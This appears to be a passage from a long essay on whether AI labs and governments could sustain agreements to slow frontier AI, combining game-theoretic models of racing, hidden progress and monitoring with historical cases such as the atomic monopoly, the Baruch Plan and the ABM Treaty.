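In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination could give safety researchers more time without the United States losing its lead. The heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

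The voluntary steps so far are small. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Since most estimates put China two to eight months behind, a single six-week delay would probably not end the United States' lead.

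Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, is far more ambitious. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train new models only in audited centres. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, Kokotajlo argues that this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in data centres large enough to declare. If the deal broke down, each side could also destroy the other's newest chips, either by using remote kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

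### A race that could end in a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is its total past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when either company's capability is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

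Until then, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits in proportion to

e^(αA − βB).

Each side's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both sides earn more if they advance equally.

A company that races develops at full speed forever, while one that paces adjusts its speed depending on who is ahead. Under pacing, two companies that are level on the safety threshold both advance at speed g, which keeps them on it. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one company is ahead, the follower races, and the leader may press on for a while before pausing until safety or its rival catches up. The leader may lose its lead by pausing, but in return its rival will slow down once the two are level.

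Which behaviour can last depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is a constant λ per year whenever the frontier is above the threshold, there are three cases:

| Risk of disaster | Result |
|---|---|
| λ below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing lasts, and two level companies cannot keep pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can last |
| λ above (1−g)α | Pacing can last, and racing at all times cannot |

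An example adapted from the paper uses g = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and a discount rate of 30% a year, which puts the limits at 5% and 10%. For two companies level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profits, and racing forever is worth 1/(0.2 + λ). If the risk λ is 3%, racing is worth 4.35 years of current profits, so both race. Neither can count on the other to pace, because a company can always get at least 4.35 by racing.

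At a risk of 9%, racing is worth only 3.45 and both companies would prefer to pace. But suppose one of them is on the threshold and a year of full-speed progress ahead of the other. If it slows down and its rival paces after catching up, it gets 3.70. If its rival catches up and keeps racing, it gets 3.40, slightly less than the 3.45 from racing all along. So the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

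A larger lead makes this harder, because the leader has to wait longer for the rival to join in. With these numbers and a 9% risk, a leader ahead by more than about 2.9 years of full-speed progress would keep racing, even if it trusted its rival to pace later. Above a 10% risk, it would slow down however far ahead it was.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress also favours pacing, since a company then gives up less growth by staying on the threshold. Patience favours pacing too when risk rises with distance above the threshold, because the worst dangers of a race come late. In Fearon's model of a declining state, by contrast, patience makes war more likely.

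The companies in the model care only about profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing easier. But a lead in the model raises the leader's profits without ever letting it stop or disarm its rival, so the model leaves out the temptation of a decisive strategic advantage.

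### Why hidden progress makes cheating attractive

The agreement is also easier to break when a company can hide its best AI models. In a second version of the model, new capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible only after a fixed delay of L years. A company that secretly races gains 1−g units of capability a year on its rival, so it is L(1−g) units ahead by the time the rival finds out. The rival can then race as well, but it cannot undo the head start.

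In the example with a 7% risk, pacing is still worth 4. Cheating is worth 3.70 if the rival notices immediately, and close to 4.55 if the rival takes a very long time to notice. The two options are equal if the rival takes about two years to notice, so pacing can last only if the rival notices sooner than that. The limit is about ten months at a risk of 6% and about six years at 9%. Below 5%, pacing can't last even if the rival notices immediately, while above 10% it can last however long the rival takes.

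These limits are long because the example uses low rates of progress, risk and discounting. If all three rates were ten times as high, a two-year limit would shrink to about ten weeks, less than the three months a company might plausibly use a model internally before selling it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. Amodei's plan starts with the same measure. Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for its competitors, but an agreement with China would need similar access to Chinese laboratories.

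### Twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies an agreement between two countries, one of which is ahead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, its speed is

a + δG,

where a is its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to copy. The follower then needs

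(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to catch up, where G is the gap at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with about 80% of its progress coming from diffusion and 20% from its own research. After the leader stops, the follower closes the first half of the gap in about four months. The second half takes about eight, because the follower increasingly has to rely on its own research. In total, it needs about 12 months to make the progress that took the leader six.

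Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, diffusion would account for 58% of that progress if the lag were eight months and 94% if it were four. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that relied only on its own research at a constant speed would close a six-month gap in six months.

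A leader could also slow down on its own without stopping. In Gan's full model, where better AI speeds up research and compute keeps growing, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader keeps its lead if it stays above that speed. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, this could take less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. But the follower would end up so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

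### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has more chips than one that starts early, so it catches up with the paused leader sooner. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day then needs 12 months to catch up, while one that waits two years needs only 5.74. The catch-up time is also the leader's response window, the time it has to notice and react.

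A shorter window requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other side finds out too late. If the other side finds out in time, the race resumes and the country gets 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so it is no better than pausing if p is at least about 32%.

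The chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring. For that chance to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The window w must then last at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
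|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Before then, inspections deter cheating by making it unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

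The date changes considerably with the terms of the agreement and with how evenly matched the countries are:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
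| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in an open race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Cannot start |

Verified safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan assumes that it lowers the risk of disaster under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes a breakout less tempting. The calculation for cheaper monitoring stops at 31.8 months because, beyond that point, Gan's 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at 31.8 months.

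A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much as usual, the window would need to be only 3.45 months and the pause could start after all. The follower would also be more tempted to cheat if the leader expected to do very well in a race, because an agreement that preserved the existing balance would then give the follower less.

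### Which results depend on assumed numbers

Some of Gan's conclusions follow from how the model works. If the follower depends partly on diffusion, catching a stopped leader takes longer than the lag. If compute grows during the pause, the window shrinks, which requires more monitoring. Similarly, for almost any choice of numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk leads to racing and longer delays make pacing harder.

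The dates are less well supported. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and on control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

Whether a breakout succeeds also depends on how success is defined. Gan counts the leader's position as lost once the follower passes it. But in one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, yet the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A follower would gain from such a breakout only if it could use its temporary lead before then.

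The countries could also change the growth of compute, which Gan takes as given. If they froze their compute along with their research, the window would stop shrinking. Plan A doesn't freeze compute, but its inspections would make it hard to use much compute in secret. If the follower could hide only 1% of its chips, its own research would run at a tenth of its normal speed, and by Gan's simple formula it would need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. The 18.9-month figure therefore shows how much Plan A's five-year pause depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips, not that the pause would fail.

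Fear of disaster can also weaken an agreement. The leader's threat to resume development deters cheating only if the leader would rather race than stay paused once it discovers that the follower has cheated. In Gan's main example it would, because the chance of disaster in a race is low enough, at 40%. Gan also tried the 80% chance from the simulated race. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead alone than race, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. But safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowered the chance of disaster in a race to 28%, the threat was believable from the start, but the pause was worth so little that it could hold only until month 0.1.

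### Fear of disaster and fear of being overtaken

A leader that keeps the asteroid ban only because it fears being overtaken has no reason to keep it once it thinks its lead is permanent. A leader that fears a shared disaster from AI still has a reason to pause, because its own AI can cause the disaster while it is ahead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, using the example with limits of 5% and 10%, a leader that no rival can ever catch would race at a 9% risk, whereas a leader only one year ahead could be willing to slow down. At an 11% risk both would slow down, and the permanent leader would do so without any agreement. An agreement that also held the follower to the slower pace would make slowing down more attractive still. At the 9% risk, the permanent leader would then prefer to slow down, because its payoff would be 4, compared with 3.45 for racing.

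Under Gan's payoffs, a leader that would win 90% of control in an open race gets 3.94 from a joint pause and 3.2 from a successful breakout. It would comply even if nobody were watching, because cheating would add danger and expense but little extra control. The same holds whenever the leader's share is above about 69%. The follower, with 10% of control, would get 1.06 from the pause and 3.2 from a successful breakout. A leader that is sure of its lead may therefore be easier to trust, and inspectors would have to concentrate on the follower.

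Fear of being overtaken can also support a pause, but for a different reason than it supports the asteroid ban. A joint pause freezes the capability gap, so a leader that expects to lose its lead can keep it longer by complying. A follower that expects to overtake has the opposite interest, and may refuse to sign unless it fears the disaster or gets something in return. A permanent leader gains nothing from freezing the gap. If it also thinks its own AI is safe, neither fear of being overtaken nor fear of the disaster gives it a reason to keep the agreement.

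## What did earlier leading powers do?

The models predict that a leader that expects to fall behind will value rules that protect it later, unless it can use its lead to stop the decline. The United States faced versions of this choice several times after 1945. Its conduct is imperfect evidence, because a state may also hold back when it lacks the means to act, when voters or allies object, or when it expects to lose more than it would gain.

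### How long would the atomic monopoly last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and no other state had one until the Soviet test of August 29, 1949. Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) adds an official forecast, and Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014) reports Truman's opinion.

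| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
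| President Harry Truman | End of the war | Never |

Only Vandenberg's date was too early, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years. The CIA's most probable date was almost four years too late, although the agency wrote its memo just 13 months before the test. In the memo, the agency acknowledged that it relied on the experience of the American, British and Canadian projects.

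Groves made one of the worst forecasts despite having the best access to secret information. He knew that a trust under his control held 97% of the world's known uranium, and a uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. Groves also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, but Stalin was willing to sacrifice almost everything else to the bomb. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

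Forecasts also followed the forecasters' interests. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected a long wait. Many others said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Their forecasts should have become shorter, because the Soviet project was getting closer to a bomb. Repeating the same forecast would have been reasonable if the hazard had been a constant 0.2 a year, since the expected wait would then always have been five years.

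Bethe and Seitz's estimate of five years implies a hazard of 0.2, and Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years implies 0.05 to 0.07. In the asteroid example with δ = 0.95, the leader kept the ban if the hazard was at least about 0.105, so a government with the same payoffs would have kept a rule if it believed Bethe and Seitz but broken it if it believed Groves.

### What espionage changed

None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design. In 1950 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. FAS cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. If these estimates are right, espionage shortened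 the US monopoly from five or six years to four, a reduction of between a fifth and a third.

The historian David Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have continued their work on a bomb without intelligence from the American project, though more slowly. Before the German invasion, they had already worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium. Even with the American design, they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and they missed their own target date by 20 months. Holloway's account makes it hard to accept the claim, in a book review published by the CIA, that the Soviet test was the direct result of infiltrating the American project.

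The American lead outlasted the monopoly. The Soviet Union was four years behind in building an atomic bomb, but the United States had more warheads until the late 1970s, a lead of about three decades. The lag for the hydrogen bomb depends on which Soviet device is counted. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who counted only nine months between the first American test and the first Soviet one. But the Soviet device of August 1953 was an intermediate type, and Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the first true Soviet superbomb to November 1955, three years after the American test.

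### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials expected a short monopoly and, as the theory predicts, favored some openness. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant urged the government to release some information about the bomb, arguing that a free country could not keep the secret for long. The physicist Niels Bohr, who was convinced that the Soviet Union would do all it could to catch up, wanted full openness and international cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected an open atomic world that month. After Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow arranged for a United Nations commission on atomic energy but otherwise did not discuss the bomb with each other until June 1946.

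That month Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, inspect all countries and punish violations, and no state could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying all bombs before setting up controls, and the talks failed.

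The United States expected to lose its monopoly and offered to give it up in exchange for a rule that would bind its successor, as the theory would lead us to expect. But the plan would have made part of the American advantage permanent. Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to build one. If the system had collapsed, the United States could have rearmed much faster, so Moscow could reasonably see the plan as restraining the Soviet Union while protecting the United States.

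By 1950 Washington had its own reason to distrust such a deal. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, warned that atomic disarmament would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack Western Europe with its larger conventional forces. It recommended accepting only agreements that the United States could enforce, or whose violation it could detect and counter in time. The leading power had become more cautious about which rules to accept because it expected to be weaker later.

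### Why the United States did not attack

The United States could also have tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that officials took the idea more seriously than they later admitted. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war, and the Air Force removed him from his post. The secretary of the Navy had also called for the country to be ready to start a war for the sake of peace.

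Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into this, because Truman was describing the 1940s using ideas about deterrence that developed later. But his conduct as president was consistent with the statement. According to Holloway, he made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, and the bombers he sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis of 1948 were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. *NSC 68* stated that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow.

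Limited military capability explains much of this restraint. The United States had only about ten atomic bombs in mid-1946. The Harmon Report, written by a military committee in 1949, found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the Soviet people's will to fight, and might strengthen it. American war plans assumed that the Soviet army would meanwhile overrun Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944. A preventive war would therefore have sacrificed the allies the United States wanted to protect, without reliably ending the Soviet programme.

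Domestic opinion mattered too. Gentile describes a strong American ideal of never striking the first blow, which made officers cautious about advocating an attack. This may explain more of the restraint after 1950, when the American arsenal was growing quickly and the Soviet one was still small. Time's *Background For War* reported that people kept talking about preventive war even after Truman had stopped officials from discussing it in public.

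Almost nothing suggests that Truman's government held back because it expected to need Soviet goodwill later. *NSC 68* considered four options: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid military build-up. It recommended the build-up, which the Korean War made politically possible. The simple models, in which the leader either keeps or breaks a rule, leave out the option of extending the lead. A leader in AI that sees its rival catching up could likewise spend more on chips and research.

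### Binding itself after 1945

American conduct towards its allies fits the theory better. In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares a state that has just won a great war to someone who has received a windfall. The state can dominate weaker states, withdraw, or use its advantage to build an order that they willingly support. To get that support, it has to convince them that it will neither exploit nor abandon them, which it can do by joining institutions that limit its own freedom.

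Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, NATO and several alliances in Asia. Just after the war, it produced more than 45% of the world's output. In Ikenberry's account, it gave up some short-term gains for rules that would still favour it when it was weaker. A larger advantage makes this exchange easier for the leader, which can wait longer for the benefits, and more attractive to weaker states, which have more to fear from the leader without such rules.

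American leaders had little reason to think that such a large share would last. Much of it existed because the war had ruined Europe and Japan, and the United States was paying to rebuild them. It was deliberately speeding up its own relative decline, which is hard to explain if it cared only about staying as far ahead as possible.

Ikenberry also considers why weaker states would agree. If they expected the leader to decline, they might do better to wait and bargain later. He argues that institutions limit what any state can gain from being temporarily on top, so losers know their losses are limited too. He thinks democracies make such limits more credible than other governments do. That would make an AI agreement between the United States and its allies easier to sustain than one with China.

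Realists reply that the order rested on American power all along. Gilpin argues that the states that win a great war write rules that suit them, and that the rules change when power shifts. In Wohlforth's summary, Gilpin also argues that as a hegemon declines, rising states gain more from challenging its order. On this view, a leader that bound itself early would benefit little from having done so after its decline, because the next leader would write new rules.

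When the Cold War ended, some realists expected NATO to weaken without the Soviet threat, and others expected allies to turn against an overwhelmingly powerful United States. Neither had happened by the end of the century. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) credits binding institutions and American self-restraint. Some realists, including Wohlforth, argued instead that other states did not resist because the United States was too strong. The case tested whether institutions survive the loss of a common enemy, but it could not show whether they protect a leader that has been overtaken, because the Soviet collapse had widened the American lead.

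The Soviet threat is also a strong rival explanation for how the order began. Washington needed allies to contain Moscow, and the allies wanted protection more than they feared American domination. The United States bound itself only loosely. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, and Ikenberry acknowledges that it tried to lock other states in while staying as free as possible itself. Foresight about decline probably helped shape these institutions, but the need for allies might have produced most of them without it.

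### Trade rules as American dominance shrank

United States trade policy shows how a leading power behaves after losing relative economic weight. The country's share of world output fell to 26% by 2023, while China's rose to 17%. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the economists Aaditya Mattoo and Robert Staiger argued in 2020 that the United States had turned from rules to bargaining based on power because it no longer saw the benefit of rules that restrict it.

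The rules required countries to balance their concessions and to offer every member the same tariffs. Under them, industrial countries cut average tariffs on manufactured goods from about 40% in 1948 to less than 5%. When two members disagreed, a panel could rule on the dispute and the losing side could appeal. The appeals body needs at least three judges to hear a case, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few were left. The body has been unable to rule since late 2019, so when a country appeals a panel's decision now, the dispute stays unresolved.

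This seems to contradict Ikenberry's account, in which a leading power should value the rules more as it passes its peak. Carvalho and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by distinguishing the size of a lead from how long it is expected to last. In their model, a hegemon wants rules, while a country that is merely dominant keeps them mainly because it fears being overtaken. So the same country could build the system in 1948 and undermine it seventy years later without changing its aims.

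But the rise of China should have created that fear. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the United States may expect a world with two leaders, in which the rules would be hard to preserve whatever it does now. China has shown no wish to take over maintaining them. If Washington thinks the next leader will ignore the rules, upholding them now would not protect it later.

The United States might also need little protection. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated what would happen if each pair among 80 economies stopped trading, and treated the side that lost less as the more powerful. The United States was stronger than all 79 partners, and China was stronger than all but the United States. In the median pair, one side's loss was more than four times the other's. If China and the United States swapped places and nothing else changed, the United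 States would still be stronger than 78 of its partners. It would lose much less by falling to second place than small countries lose when the rules disappear. This weakens the theory when only two states are in contention, because the one that falls behind may still be strong enough to do without the rules.

Domestic politics offers a simpler explanation. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study of 23 developed economies, which found that voters had moved towards isolationism since the early 1990s and that their governments had followed. Protectionist measures have also increased outside the United States and China. If voters drove the change, the American government might have abandoned the rules regardless of what it expected about China.

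Nineteenth-century Britain is an unclear precedent. It repealed its grain tariffs in 1846, signed a trade treaty with France in 1860 and helped spread similar treaties across Europe. Carvalho and colleagues say that it shifted towards power-based practices late in the century, as it began to lose its dominance. But it did not adopt a general tariff until 1932, decades after the United States had overtaken its economy. British politicians argued fiercely about tariffs around 1900, and free trade survived because many voters associated it with cheap food. Fear of the next leading power had little to do with it.

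If a leader breaks the rules, other countries can try to keep them going without it. Carvalho and colleagues call this "WTO − 1" and note that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has raised the idea. It removes the country most tempted to cheat, but the remaining members lose the gains of trading with it under the rules. This would not work for the asteroid ban, because a group of states that left the asteroids alone would leave more for the leader.

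### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build defences that could protect their whole territory from nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers on both sides for five years. The United States was ahead in missile-defence technology, but the Soviet Union already had more long-range land-based missiles and was adding missiles faster. The United States thus gave up the chance to lead in missile defence in return for limits on the Soviet missile build-up.

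Expected decline was probably only part of the reason. Defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them more cheaply with extra warheads and decoys. In 1969 the American system survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. The United States did not have to be very far-sighted to give up defences of so little use. It finished its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months because the site offered so little protection.

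The treaty also survived a serious violation. American satellites spotted an illegally placed Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty. The risk was tolerable because one radar did not amount to a nationwide missile defence, and the Soviet Union would have needed years to build the rest in view of American satellites.

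In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so six months later. By then Russia's economy was about 3% the size of America's, and no rival looked likely to threaten the American lead in missile defence for a long time. In the asteroid model's terms, the hazard had fallen and the leader dropped the rule. The prize had also grown, because Washington now wanted a defence against a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, which was easier than stopping a Soviet attack. Either change could explain the decision.

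Bush withdrew from the treaty without breaking it, under a clause that allowed a party to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Most arms control treaties contain a similar clause, so a leading power that loses interest in an agreement can usually leave it legally.

The consequences came slowly. The day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, but that treaty on nuclear warheads had never entered into force, and Russia had signed a new warhead agreement with Bush three weeks earlier. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several weapons designed to get past American defences and said Russia had built them because of the withdrawal. Russia might have wanted them anyway, but a leading power that assumes a weak rival will stay weak can be wrong within two decades.

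### The making of the Outer Space Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the ban on claiming territory in space while they were still racing to the Moon. Each submitted a draft in June 1966, and they settled the text by December and opened the treaty for signature in January 1967. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and in February 1966 it made the first soft landing on the Moon. The United States landed a probe there four months later and had pulled ahead in crewed flight. Neither could be confident of getting people to the Moon first, and each had reason to fear what the other might claim if it got there first.

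This uncertainty made agreement easier. A state that does not know whether it will lead or follow has reason to want a rule that protects the follower, as long as losing the race would hurt more than winning it would help. The two governments could also save money by giving up one form of competition, which mattered to President Lyndon Johnson while the United States was paying for the war in Vietnam.

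Two and a half years later, the United States had a monopoly on landing people on the Moon. It landed twelve between July 1969 and December 1972, and no other state has landed anyone there. The United States claimed no lunar territory, and in 1969 Congress passed a law stating that the flag its astronauts planted was a symbol of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty.

United States compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims looks like the best example of a leader keeping exactly the rule at issue, but the country had little to gain by breaking it. Nobody could make money from lunar land in 1969, and a claim would have offended most of the world. When asteroid mining began to look plausible, the United States passed a law in 2015 allowing private ownership of extracted resources, which narrows the ban's practical effect while leaving the treaty in place. No state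 has yet been able to profit from taking the asteroids, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence that a state able to do so would respect it.

### Great powers in decline

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) examines 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power's share of economic output fell far enough for it to lose its rank among the great powers. In 11 to 15 of them, depending on how strictly one counts, the declining state retrenched, meaning it cut its military spending or its commitments abroad, or relied more on allies. Six of the 15 later recovered their rank, but none of the three that did not retrench (France in the 1880s, Germany in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s) recovered theirs.

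This is good evidence against the idea that declining powers usually lash out, but weaker evidence that retrenchment works. If the six recoveries had fallen at random among the 18 cases, none of the three states that didn't retrench would have recovered about 27% of the time. Retrenchment is also different from keeping agreements, since a state can withdraw from a distant colony and break a treaty in the same year.

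Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin when the state with the strongest military expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In his account, Germany's leaders chose war in 1914 because they believed Russia, with its larger population and growing railway network, would be too strong for them within a few years. Many historians give more weight to miscalculation and to the alliances that drew other states in, but German generals did voice fear of Russia's growth before the war.

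The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they examine different kinds of states. MacDonald and Parent selected states that had already slipped in economic rank, usually after a gradual decline. Copeland argues that the dangerous state is one that is still at its military peak but expects to decline. MacDonald and Parent would not count Germany in 1914 as a declining power, because its economy was still rising. An AI leader could easily resemble Copeland's Germany, with the best armed forces of the day and good reason to expect its advantage to disappear soon.

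### How an AI lead differs

An AI lead changes faster than any of these earlier leads did. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, while most measurements put China two to eight months behind in AI. The United States spent about seven years building its postwar institutions and two and a half years negotiating the ABM Treaty. A new AI capability could spread to the rival before diplomats agree on how to limit it.

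Advances in AI can also be easier to hide than nuclear tests. In September 1949 American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the discovery less than a month after the explosion. A laboratory that trains a much better model and uses it only internally leaves no comparable trace. Gordin notes that the Americans in the 1940s had only one rival to watch and one technology to predict, whose details they already knew. Even so, most of their forecasts were years off, and few forecasters specified whether they meant a first test, a sizable stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are also vague, partly because nobody knows exactly what it will look like, and companies now guard many of the relevant secrets.

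AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. Even with the American design, Soviet scientists needed hundreds of thousands of workers and several years to make the plutonium for one bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. Chips are therefore the closest equivalent to uranium, and the United States controls a large share of them, though far less than the 97% of known uranium that Groves had. But if chips are as replaceable as Congolese uranium was, a government that relies on them could overestimate how long its lead will last, as Groves did.

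Fast copying could also help the leader. In the 1940s it took years to turn a scientific lead into an arsenal, and this delay was one of the main reasons the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. A new AI model can run on every suitable chip its owner has within days. A leader could therefore use its whole advantage at once in cyberattacks, which depend mostly on software. It would still have to build missiles, interceptors and mines on asteroids, and for these the atomic monopoly remains a reasonable guide to how little a country may be able to do with a short lead.
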